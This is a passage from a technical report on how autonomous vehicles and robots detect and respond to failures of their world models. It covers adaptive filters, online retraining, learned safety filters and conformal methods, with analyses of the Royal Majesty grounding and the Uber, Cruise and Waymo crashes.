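- When the error is larger than one expected standard deviation, calculate how much relaxation would make the reading least surprising. Keep this value as a candidate, and update the estimate in the ordinary way.
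- When the next reading arrives, try two updates, one with the candidate and one without it.
- Keep whichever leaves the new reading less surprising.

In the distance example, the 50 m reading moves the estimate to 42.5 m as usual and produces a relaxation strength of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter then predicts 41.5 m for the next reading. If the sensor reports 49 m, the filter keeps the relaxation, its gain jumps to 0.93, and the estimate moves to 48.5 m. If the sensor reports 39 m, the filter drops the relaxation and the estimate moves to 40.9 m. This distinguishes a real change from a glitch without any prior figure for how often either occurs. The filter applies the relaxation only after the next reading supports it, but it makes the ordinary update immediately, so after a glitch the estimate is still almost 2 m too long.

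Shinohara and colleagues tested the method in simulation. A hidden value between 0 and 100 stayed constant except for sudden changes, and the readings contained noise and occasional outliers. Changes and outliers were equally common and came from the same uniform distribution, so the filter could not distinguish them by the first reading alone. When each occurred in 1% of readings, the filter kept the relaxation at the next step after 66% of changes and 12% of outliers. Some missed changes were unavoidable because they were smaller than the noise's standard deviation of 10.

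The Sage–Husa filter also came to respond differently to changes and outliers, but even at its fastest setting the difference peaked after four readings instead of one. None of its 51 settings beat the new method at both tracking changes and staying stable after outliers. A Bayesian filter given the true rates of changes and outliers tracked changes better than the new method and had lower overall error, but it was less stable after outliers.

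That last comparison does not show that deferring is better than weighing explicit hypotheses. The Bayesian filter in the test merges its three explanations into a single mean and variance after every reading. After an ambiguous reading, its estimate moves about halfway, and it keeps no separate record of the two possibilities, so it cannot use the next reading to decide between them. A filter that kept them separate, like the one of Fisch and colleagues, would have been a stronger comparison. Shinohara and colleagues also list limitations. The test covered one quantity with Gaussian noise and equal rates of changes and outliers. When each occurred in 5% of readings, deferring delayed the response to changes so often that some settings of the simpler filters had a lower overall error.

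### Learning a new model in operation

If no model in the set fits any more, the system has to learn a new one. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, let DreamerV3 retrain itself while the robot is running. The program tracks the same kind of multi-step prediction error as their earlier anomaly detector, and also the error in the predicted reward, the score the robot learns to maximise. Retraining begins when either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average.

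The robot keeps operating during retraining and collects new data. The program uses these data to update first the world model and then the network that chooses actions. It ignores all data from before the change because they may follow rules that no longer hold. Retraining ends when the reward, the prediction errors and several internal measures of learning have settled. Domberg and Schildbach watch several measures because any one of them can be misleading. For example, the action network may stop improving only because the world model has not yet learned the harder situations.

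They tried three robots:

- In a simulated walking figure, they halved the gear ratio of one joint at random. Over ten runs, it was walking again within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, though it still tripped now and then.
- In a simulated four-legged robot, they cut the speed of the three motors in one hind leg to a third. Over nine runs, its gait became stable after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes. In a further run the measures never settled, and the program gave up.
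- They moved a model car, a tenth of full size, from simulation to a real track. It drove jerkily and crashed at first. Its driving stabilised after about eight minutes, and retraining ended after about 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes.

They then put socks on the real car's rear wheels to make them slip. The reward fell by about 20% and the car sometimes spun in corners, but the average prediction error hardly rose. The error in the car's rate of turning peaked clearly, but averaging over all the variables diluted the peak. The car learned to drive a little more slowly.

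Retraining thus takes thousands of times longer than the tenth of a second in which a filter corrects its state, so it cannot help with the surprise that triggers it. It also replaces the network used in any earlier tests. Domberg and Schildbach warn that a system that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, and they consider such exploration a frequent "dealbreaker" in the real world. They suggest rule-based limits or a supervising controller, but tested neither.

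The trigger may also fail to start retraining if tyres wear slowly enough, because it compares the error with a rolling average that can rise along with the error.

More seriously, the trigger does not distinguish between causes of prediction failure. Every fault in the experiments was a real change in the robot or its surroundings, so a new model was the right remedy. Suppose instead that a knock to the sensor's mounting makes every distance read 3 m too long. The prediction errors rise, retraining begins, and the program learns to predict the faulty readings. The errors then fall, the measures settle, and retraining ends as if it had succeeded. If the reward depends on the same sensor, it may recover too. The fault, which the system had initially detected, would then be a systemic misperception that no longer causes surprise.

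## How can a system act safely while its model is in doubt?

A system whose model is in doubt usually has to act before it can find out what is wrong. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car that waits for three confirming frames at ten frames a second travels 9 m. If Level 2 then reasons for one second, the car travels another 30 m. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 75 m more, so the car can stop in time only if the obstacle first surprises it at least 114 m away. At 100 m, the car has about 0.8 seconds in total to confirm and reason. At 60 m, it would still hit the obstacle at 13 metres per second even if it braked immediately.

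The car can gain time by starting a mild response immediately. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared during the second it spends reasoning and at 6 afterwards, it stops in 94 metres instead of 105. If the alarm is false, it has lost only 2 metres per second of speed.

Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, propose a fast level of neural networks and a slow level of symbolic reasoning, much like the two levels of Jha and colleagues. When an object appears suddenly, they rule out the slow level and argue that the fast level's answer should be suitably cautious. Their architecture imitates human thinking, but they concede that psychology gives little support for this rule. In gambling experiments, people under time pressure sometimes take bigger risks, so engineers have to design the caution in.

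### Planning for every live explanation

A cautious system can choose an action that is safe under every explanation it still considers plausible. Salay and Czarnecki do this with a credible set, which is a smallest set of classes whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level. In their example, a pedestrian is walking beside a bicycle, and the classifier gives 0.55 to cyclist, 0.40 to pedestrian and 0.05 to car. The most probable class is wrong, but the 95% credible set, {cyclist, pedestrian}, includes the correct one. If the vehicle chooses an action that is safe for both classes, it will be safe at least 95% of the time.

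This guarantee requires the classifier to be calibrated, so that of all the objects to which it assigns a 0.40 probability of being a pedestrian, 40% are pedestrians. The probabilities must be calibrated for every class, not only the most probable one, because the set depends on all of them. A classifier can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident at dusk, so engineers would have to check its calibration separately in each condition. The probabilities also cover only the classes on the list, so if the object is something else, the set cannot contain its true class.

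A 95% level is also low for a car that may classify thousands of objects a day, and the rule ignores how much harm a mistake would do. In the last section, a pedestrian seen only by the camera had a 4% chance of being real. A 95% credible set would contain only "nobody there", and the car could drive on. A designer could instead set a separate threshold for each class, so that a pedestrian stays in the set at a far lower probability than a plastic bag does.

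It is also hard to tell which class is the more cautious assumption. Salay and Czarnecki suggest treating an object that could be a cyclist or a pedestrian as a pedestrian. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) models a similar choice between a pedestrian and a Segway rider. The pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction along one axis, and the rider at up to 8 metres per second in one direction only. After two seconds, the pedestrian could be up to 4 metres away on either side, and the rider up to 16 metres away on one side. Neither range contains the other, so the car has to leave room for both.

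Hu's safety filter, a kind of monitor, stops guarding against a class when its probability falls below a threshold, 0.2 in this example. This lets the car drive less cautiously as it learns. However, the simulated person, which Hu trained as an adversary, learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief close to even, so the car has to keep allowing for both classes. It is more dangerous if the belief settles on the wrong class, because the filter then ignores the movements that the real person can make. Hu therefore concentrates the safety check on situations where the inference is likely to be reliable.

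The same approach works for doubts about the car itself. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated cruise control with eight models of the car, one for each combination of two masses, two road slopes and two strengths of response to the controls. A drive counted as safe if the car always kept a gap of at least 3 m plus the distance it covers in 1.5 seconds. A filter that guarded against all eight models kept 2,375 of 2,400 drives safe (99%), while one that used a single model kept 1,785 safe (74%). A third filter used only the models that had recently predicted best and added a margin based on recent errors. It kept 2,262 drives safe (94%), and in a separate test it took 21% less computing time than the filter with all eight models. The car never collided with any of the filters in use.

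Keeping all eight models was not enough on its own. With a simpler rule that only required the next gap to be long enough, 1,993 drives were safe. The best filter also prevented the spare distance from shrinking by more than a fifth per step, so the vehicle began to slow down earlier. The test conditions were also favourable, since the mass, slope and response in each matched one of the eight models. When no action satisfied all the models, the filters applied maximum braking, which Zhou and colleagues note may break the condition on which their guarantee depends.

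### Ghosts

A system can also prepare for some surprises. Jha and colleagues do this with the ghosts described in the last section, such as a possible vehicle behind a lorry. The planner avoids any choice that would be dangerous if the vehicle were there, so when the car can see past the lorry, neither a vehicle nor an empty road is a surprise. The lorry may also prevent another driver from seeing the autonomous car, in which case Level 2 can allow for a wider range of movements by that driver. Level 2 can also increase the uncertainty about the road ahead when many brake lights come on.

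A ghost, meaning a pedestrian the car assumes could be hidden from view, limits how fast the car can safely drive. Suppose a pedestrian could step out from behind a van 10 m ahead. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² within one frame of seeing her, it can stop in time from up to 37 km/h. If it has to confirm her over three frames and then reason for a second, it can stop in time only from 20 km/h or less. Planning for the ghost removes most of that delay because the car has already decided what to do if someone appears.

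Ghosts become a problem when there are too many of them. On a street lined with parked cars, someone could step out 3 m ahead at any moment, and a car that must be able to stop in time can't exceed about 20 km/h even if it reacts within one frame. Jha and colleagues give ghosts a low probability, but do not explain how the planner should use it. The car drives very slowly if the planner treats every ghost as real, and ghosts have no effect if it ignores low-probability objects. To choose how much weight to give ghosts between these extremes, a designer needs evidence about how often people step out from behind parked cars.

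### Handing over to a simpler controller

A different approach is to stop relying on the doubtful part of the system. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, well-verified one stands by. The important quantity is the recoverable region *R*, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. At each step, the complex controller may act only if

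every state that could follow its action lies in *R*

A simple controller takes over before the system can leave *R*, the set of states from which that controller can still keep it safe. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second and its simple controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At that speed, *R* contains all gaps of 75 m or more. The car covers 3 m between decisions, so the simple controller has to take over when the gap is below 78 m. This rule would work equally well whether the cause was a software fault, a sensor glitch or a bad plan, provided that the system knows the gap and the braking power.

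The measured distance and the assumed braking are the quantities in doubt after a surprise. If the distance sensor reads 3 metres too long, the simple controller in a Simplex design can take over 3 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at 6 metres per second. If a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car hits it at about 21 metres per second. Simplex suits machines whose physics engineers know well and whose state they can measure with trusted sensors. A self-driving car can measure its own speed this way, but it relies on learned perception to locate pedestrians.

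Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this dependence by giving the emergency system its own simple sensing and a very narrow task, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. A car would need several such systems for different situations, and running them all at once could raise too many false alarms, so they add a selector that switches between them. The selector would probably need machine learning to recognise the situation, but they think this task is simple enough that weaker assurance would suffice. Even so, a mistake by the selector could turn off the emergency system the car needs.

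A fallback that does more than brake needs its own model. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second makes a controlled stop at 2 metres per second squared when its main model is in doubt. The stop takes 15 seconds and 225 metres. To pull over during that time, the fallback needs a model of where the lanes and the hard shoulder are and whether anyone is beside the car. Stopping in its lane requires less information but leaves the car standing in fast traffic.

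If engineers can't calculate the recoverable region, they can set the switching threshold from recorded failures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes this for a robot that must not spill a bottle. The threshold is set from runs that ended in a spill, and it limits the chance of accepting a sequence of actions that causes one. The alarms in section 5 lacked this guarantee because their thresholds limited only false alarms. The guarantee requires exchangeable runs, as before, and enough failures to set the threshold. Limiting the chance to 5% requires at least 19 spills, and engineers can't collect car crashes in the same way.

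### Learning which states are recoverable

For a robot that sees through cameras, nobody can write down the recoverable region as a formula. A latent safety filter learns it instead, inside a world model. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, start from a safety margin *l(z)*, which is negative when the latent state *z* is a failure. A classifier learns the margin from recordings that people have labelled safe or failed. The safety value *V(z)* is the lowest margin the robot will meet from that state on, if it does its best to stay safe:

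V(zₜ) = min { l(zₜ), maxₐ V(zₜ₊₁) }

A state's safety value is the smaller of its own margin and the value of the best state the robot can reach next. In the braking example, where the margin is the gap, a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a gap of 100 m has a margin of 100 but a value of 25, because 25 m will remain after it has braked as hard as it can. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable.

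The filter predicts the next latent state under the planned action. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action, and otherwise a learned safety policy takes over. This has the same structure as Simplex, but both the recoverable region and the fallback are learned from futures that the world model predicted. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. A simulated car drove towards a hazard that was missing from the training data, and the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the other side. A filter that learns from such predictions will classify the hazard as harmless.

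Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state. It counts strong disagreement between them as a failure, like a collision, and tries to avoid it. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, which monitors the safety value. If the value after a step is lower than the filter predicted, ACoFi raises the value required for a planned action to go through. Cao and Bansal measure a form of prediction error, the difference between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the next observation.

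| Filter | Sign of doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | Predictors disagree about the next state | Avoids the uncertain states |
| ACoFi | Safety value turns out lower than expected | Hands over to the safety policy earlier |
| Cao and Bansal | Observed state differs from the predicted one | Assumes the worst state within a radius of the prediction |

Cao and Bansal's filter searches the latent states within a set radius of its next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds to decide whether to intervene. The radius grows with the filter's recent prediction errors. When these errors are small, the lowest value is close to that of the predicted state, so the filter rarely intervenes. Larger errors make the search cover more states, and the filter intervenes earlier.

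### A radius that adapts

To set the radius, Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference, a method from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, it does not need exchangeable data, because it corrects itself as it goes. Let *α* be the share of steps on which the error may exceed the radius, and let errₜ be 1 if it does so at step *t* and 0 if not. The radius at each step is the value that a share 1 − αₜ of the past errors stayed below, and

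αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Cao and Bansal set *α* to 0.2 and the step size *λ* to 0.05. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and each hit raises αₜ by 0.01. αₜ cannot move far outside the range 0 to 1, because the radius becomes infinite when αₜ reaches 0, so the next step must be a hit, and when αₜ reaches 1, the next step counts as a miss. The rises and falls must therefore balance in the long run, with four hits for every miss. Over *T* steps, the share of misses is within 17/T of 0.2, whatever the data.

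That bound guarantees less than it appears to. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) points out that the proof uses only this balancing, so a method that picks its sets at random between the two extremes would satisfy the same bound. The bound also does not limit when the misses happen. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a rule that ignores the data and uses the largest radius for the first 80% of steps and a radius of zero for the rest. This rule meets the 20% target, but in a run of 1,000 steps at ten a second, it could leave the robot without protection for the last 20 seconds.

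Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a search too far from the prediction would include latent states that correspond to nothing real. They take the cap from calibration runs. For each run, they find the radius that covers all but a share α_traj of its errors, and they choose the cap so that it is large enough for all but a share α_cal of runs. Their theorem combines this with the adaptive bound. With probability at least 1 − α_cal,

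share of steps with a miss ≤ α + α_traj + 17/T

With the settings for the simulated arm, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the radius is too small on at most 30% of steps plus 17 more. With the settings for the real robot, the limit is 45% of steps plus 17 more, with 75% probability. The real robot made 15 decisions a second, so the radius could be too small on 56% of steps in a ten-second run, and on every step in the first two seconds, without contradicting the theorem.

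The cap also brings back the assumption that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which the adaptive method was meant to avoid. The theorem needs this assumption because if the world changes so much that every error exceeds the cap, every step is a miss, however low αₜ falls. After a surprise, the assumption is doubtful. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter itself can break it if its recovery movements do not occur in the calibration runs. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses a related problem by enlarging the radius in proportion to how much the robot's policy has changed, which works if engineers can bound the effect of that change.

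Even a radius that covered every error would not make the robot safe. The radius limits how far the next latent state may be from the prediction, but both the safety value of that state and the safety policy that takes over were learned in the faulty world model. The encoder also uses the prediction to infer the observed state, so the error can stay small when a misperception affects both. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and offers no formal guarantee of safety.

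### The slippery road

Cao and Bansal first tested the filters on a simulated car that can only steer. They trained its world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In their example drive, the car entered the zone at the tenth step, and the prediction error rose sharply. The radius grew, the worst-case value fell, and the safety policy steered the car past the obstacle. The car crashed with each of the other filters.

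UNISafe's measure of disagreement stayed below its threshold until the collision, and a map of the whole area showed no visible difference between the inside and outside of the slippery zone. The measure depends on the current latent state and the planned action, before the outcome is known. All the networks had learned from the same ordinary drives, so they all predicted that the car would move the ordinary distance. Berger and colleagues had found similar false confidence in long imagined sequences, but here it appeared in single steps that the car could have checked. Seo and colleagues do say that UNISafe assumes no unknown disturbances during operation, so the slippery zone was outside the conditions they designed it for.

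ACoFi's signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. The signal compares two safety values that come from the same training, so they can agree while both are wrong. Huriot and colleagues also used the learned safety value to measure ACoFi's results, counting a step as unsafe when the value was too low. In a test where a simulated car had to reach goals among obstacles, they counted 140 unsafe steps in 1,000 with a fixed threshold and 20 with the most cautious version of ACoFi. These figures show that the filter kept the car away from states it rated as dangerous, but they are only indirect evidence that it prevented collisions.

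### A vase and a tomato

The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 runs, of which 1,286 had failed. In ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the others. In one run, Cao and Bansal decoded the worst latent state the search had found into an image, which suggested that the planned movement could topple the vase. An engineer could use such images to check why the filter intervened.

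Cao and Bansal then changed the time step of the world model or delayed its observations by two or four frames. Their filter still had the highest success rate, with far fewer failures than ACoFi or a latent filter that does not adapt. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished because its disagreement measure repeatedly crossed the threshold, the safety policy took over each time, and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that the networks disagree more in this task because its images, actions and contacts are more complex. Their own filter also left more runs unfinished than before, because the arm's normal controller had never learned to resume after an intervention.

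UNISafe failed to react to the slippery road and reacted too often with the arm. Predictors can largely agree when the world has changed, and strongly disagree when the robot is doing something unusual but harmless.

The last test used a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. In ordinary conditions, all four filters prevented many of the recorded failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe still prevented many, but the other two prevented few. With observations delayed by ten frames, or two-thirds of a second, Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best.

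These results are encouraging, but each filter had only 20 failed recordings to rescue in each condition. Even if a filter had rescued all 20, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The replays also repeated fixed commands, so the test did not show how a normal controller would behave after the filter stepped in, and UNISafe could not stall as it had in simulation. Searching for the worst state raised the average step time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels 1.2 m in 40 milliseconds and 30 m during a second of reasoning at Level 2, so a filter like this could act while Level 2 is still looking for the cause.

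### Is more caution always safer?

More intervention does not reliably reduce failures. Seo and colleagues tested several filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Each filter ran from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Share of actions overridden | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 7% | 30% | 1% |
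| UNISafe | 38% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with random noise counted as uncertainty | 51% | 18% | 28% |
| COMBO, a generally pessimistic learning method | 55% | 41% | 12% |

COMBO overrode more actions than any other filter but failed as often as the system did with no filter, since overriding an action helps only if the replacement is better. The version of UNISafe that also counted random noise as uncertainty failed slightly less often than the standard one, but it left more than three times as many tasks unfinished. That trade-off may be acceptable for a robot arm, which can usually stop halfway without harm, but an unfinished manoeuvre by a car on a motorway can itself be a hazard.

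Hard braking can cause a collision from behind. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the driver 30 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate. The second car will hit the first at a relative speed of 9 metres per second. If the first car brakes at only 2 metres per second squared and the driver behind still brakes at 6, the gap shrinks by less than 4 metres before their speeds match. The mild early response described at the start of this section therefore helps the traffic behind as well as the traffic ahead. Where the car stops also matters. A car that stops because it is in doubt may come to rest on a level crossing or in the path of an ambulance, and real vehicles have done harm both by stopping and by pulling over.

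Sometimes no available action is safe under every explanation. Salay and Czarnecki note this limit of the credible set, and the other worst-case methods share it. For example, an object on the road might be either a plastic bag or a person lying down, with a lorry close behind the car and no free lane beside it. Driving on is safe only if the object is a bag, and hard braking is safe only if the lorry driver reacts in time. Both actions fail a worst-case test, so the car has to weigh how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. If hitting a person would be 50 times as bad as the expected harm from braking hard in front of the lorry, the car should brake when the chance of a person is above 1 in 50. Those probabilities come from the model in doubt, but the decision is not very sensitive to them unless they are close to the threshold.

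Extra caution in the model can make every plan look dangerous where one looked safe before. Even ghosts can do this, though Jha and colleagues expect them only to make the car safer. A car might be travelling at 20 m/s with a real pedestrian 30 m ahead and a ghost in the next lane that has a 1% chance of being a vehicle. The monitor rejects braking in lane, which takes 33 m, and changing lanes, which might hit the ghost. With no approved plan, the fallback brakes as hard as it can and the car hits the pedestrian at 23 km/h, although the ghost is almost certainly not a vehicle. The model was safely approximate throughout, since no dangerous plan ever looked safe, but that definition does not help the car choose when every plan looks dangerous.

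## What do real accidents show?

In most of the accidents and incidents below, the system had data that contradicted its world model before the harm occurred, and the failure usually lay in how it used those data. None of these systems used the architecture that Jha and colleagues propose, so "surprise" here means that new data contradicted the model and the software reacted in some way. Two of the accounts come from investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The others rely largely on what the operators disclosed.

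### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

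About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. This method did not correct for wind and current, which pushed the ship steadily west.

The autopilot was designed to sound an alarm if its own dead-reckoning estimate differed from the GPS receiver's position by more than 200 m. Once the receiver had switched modes, both estimates used the same compass and speed log, so they stayed almost identical while the real error grew to more than 150 times the limit. This is the shared bias described in section 4, which comparing the two estimates cannot reveal.

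The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read that mark. The autopilot's makers expected a receiver without satellites to send empty fields, stop sending or repeat one position, and the autopilot would have alerted the crew in any of these cases. The receiver's backup mode instead supplied plausible, changing positions, so the autopilot did not detect the loss of satellites. The receiver also chirped for one second and showed "DR" on a small screen, but the officers said they noticed neither.

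The ship carried an independent source, a radio navigation system called Loran-C, but the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time. Near Bermuda, Loran-C and GPS positions normally differed by up to a mile. The error grew at about half a mile an hour on average, so even an alarm with a two-mile tolerance would probably have sounded within six hours, more than a day before the grounding. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that the crew had made no deliberate cross-checks.

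Misleading evidence also supported the officers' expectations. The chief officer saw a radar target at the time, bearing and distance at which he expected the buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck far to the west. Later, the lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water ahead, and the second officer did not see the next buoy. He took no action, and testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He trusted the autopilot, which had detected nothing unexpected, over several surprising observations.

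### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 m away and travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s).

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle's usual goal was to continue along its lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as static. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

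| Seconds before impact | Classification | Used tracking history? | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, by radar | No, first detection | None |
| 5.2 | Other, by lidar | No | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, by lidar | No | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, by lidar | Yes | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other, by lidar | Only while the class stays the same | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
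| 2.6 | Bicycle, by lidar | No | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, by lidar | Yes | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other, by lidar | No | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, by lidar | No | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian would have moved about 5 metres sideways between 5.2 and 1.5 seconds before impact. A filter that kept her positions could have estimated this movement without classifying her. The software instead discarded her earlier positions each time it assigned her a new class, and it did not predict that she would enter the car's path until she was already partly in it.

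Jha and colleagues attribute the crash to a tracker whose model contained too little information about the world, and to a method of combining sensor data that ignored the model's previous state. They conclude that a system should be cautious about making large changes to its model in response to a single sensor reading. The crash supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that predictive processing is necessary. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its class changed, which a conventional tracker can also do. Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software did use a short history, but it still predicted movement along the lane because of the goal it had assigned to the object.

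The software's response made matters worse. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it feared false alarms. The software also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly braking could build up. If braking within those limits could not prevent a collision, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

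Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the suppression began. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop in about 21 m. Full braking at that moment would therefore have stopped the car or left only a slow impact. If the one-second delay had been removed but the limit on how quickly braking could build up had remained, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, instead of the actual 39 mph.

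The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, which removed an independent monitor of the kind described in section 1.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

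On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

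The car was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan. At 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did. The car stopped tracking her reliably about a second later, although its sensors still detected her. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when immediate braking would have avoided contact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

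The collision detector registered the impact but wrongly classed it as a side collision. It relied on object tracking from just before impact, when the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar. The software chose the car's next action by the type of collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car would pull over out of traffic after many collisions and stay where it was after others. Because it had recorded a side collision, it began to pull over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, another contributing error was that the car failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

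The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again at 1.83 seconds, only a twentieth of a second later. Yet because it was stationary, it had far more time to look for the cause than the moving cars in the last section. Staying stopped was also much safer if there was any real chance that someone was underneath. The car's recent record included a pedestrian who had been hit and then disappeared from tracking. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs after the collision but did not classify or track them.

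A second surprise stopped the car. The trapped woman's body resisted the car's movement, and at 3.8 seconds the left front wheel began to spin. Two seconds later, the wheel slip triggered a degraded mode in the software, and the car stopped at 8.8 seconds. It would otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The software still had not recognised that anyone was trapped, so it took a better action without finding the right explanation. This supports using a fallback that stops the car when its motion is abnormal, whatever the reason.

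Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's permission to move again. Operators connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Cruise later changed the collision detector and reported that the car would have remained stationary with the new software.

### A towed pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the central turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right, where the Waymo car was approaching from behind. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

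Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly even though the car had detected an obstacle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) does not give the predicted path or the size of the prediction errors, so readers cannot tell from it whether the system registered surprise.

An alarm could miss such an error because it starts small. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the pickup moved at 10 metres per second with its body pointed 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. If the software expected it to move along the line of its body, the prediction would be 0.34 m too far to one side after a tenth of a second, but nearly 7 m after two seconds. Each new frame would correct the pickup's position but not the motion model, so the next forecast would repeat the error. An alarm that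 checks only one frame ahead might treat 0.34 m as noise, even though the planner depends on the two-second forecast. A test for errors that persist in one direction would be more likely to detect the problem.

Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* describes a similar accident, in which one of the company's cars ran into the back of a bus at about 10 mph after an error in predicting how articulated vehicles move. In both cases, the software had trouble with two connected bodies that did not move like one ordinary vehicle.

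The second collision in Phoenix also shows a limit of updating within one car. Whatever the first car recorded about the pickup did not prevent the next one from making the same mistake. Waymo began installing a correction nine days later, on 20 December, and finished updating the affected vehicles on 12 January. That is quick for a software release, but too slow to help a car that meets the same truck within minutes of the first.

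### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm the situation. It said its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut had caused a surge of requests for confirmation, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

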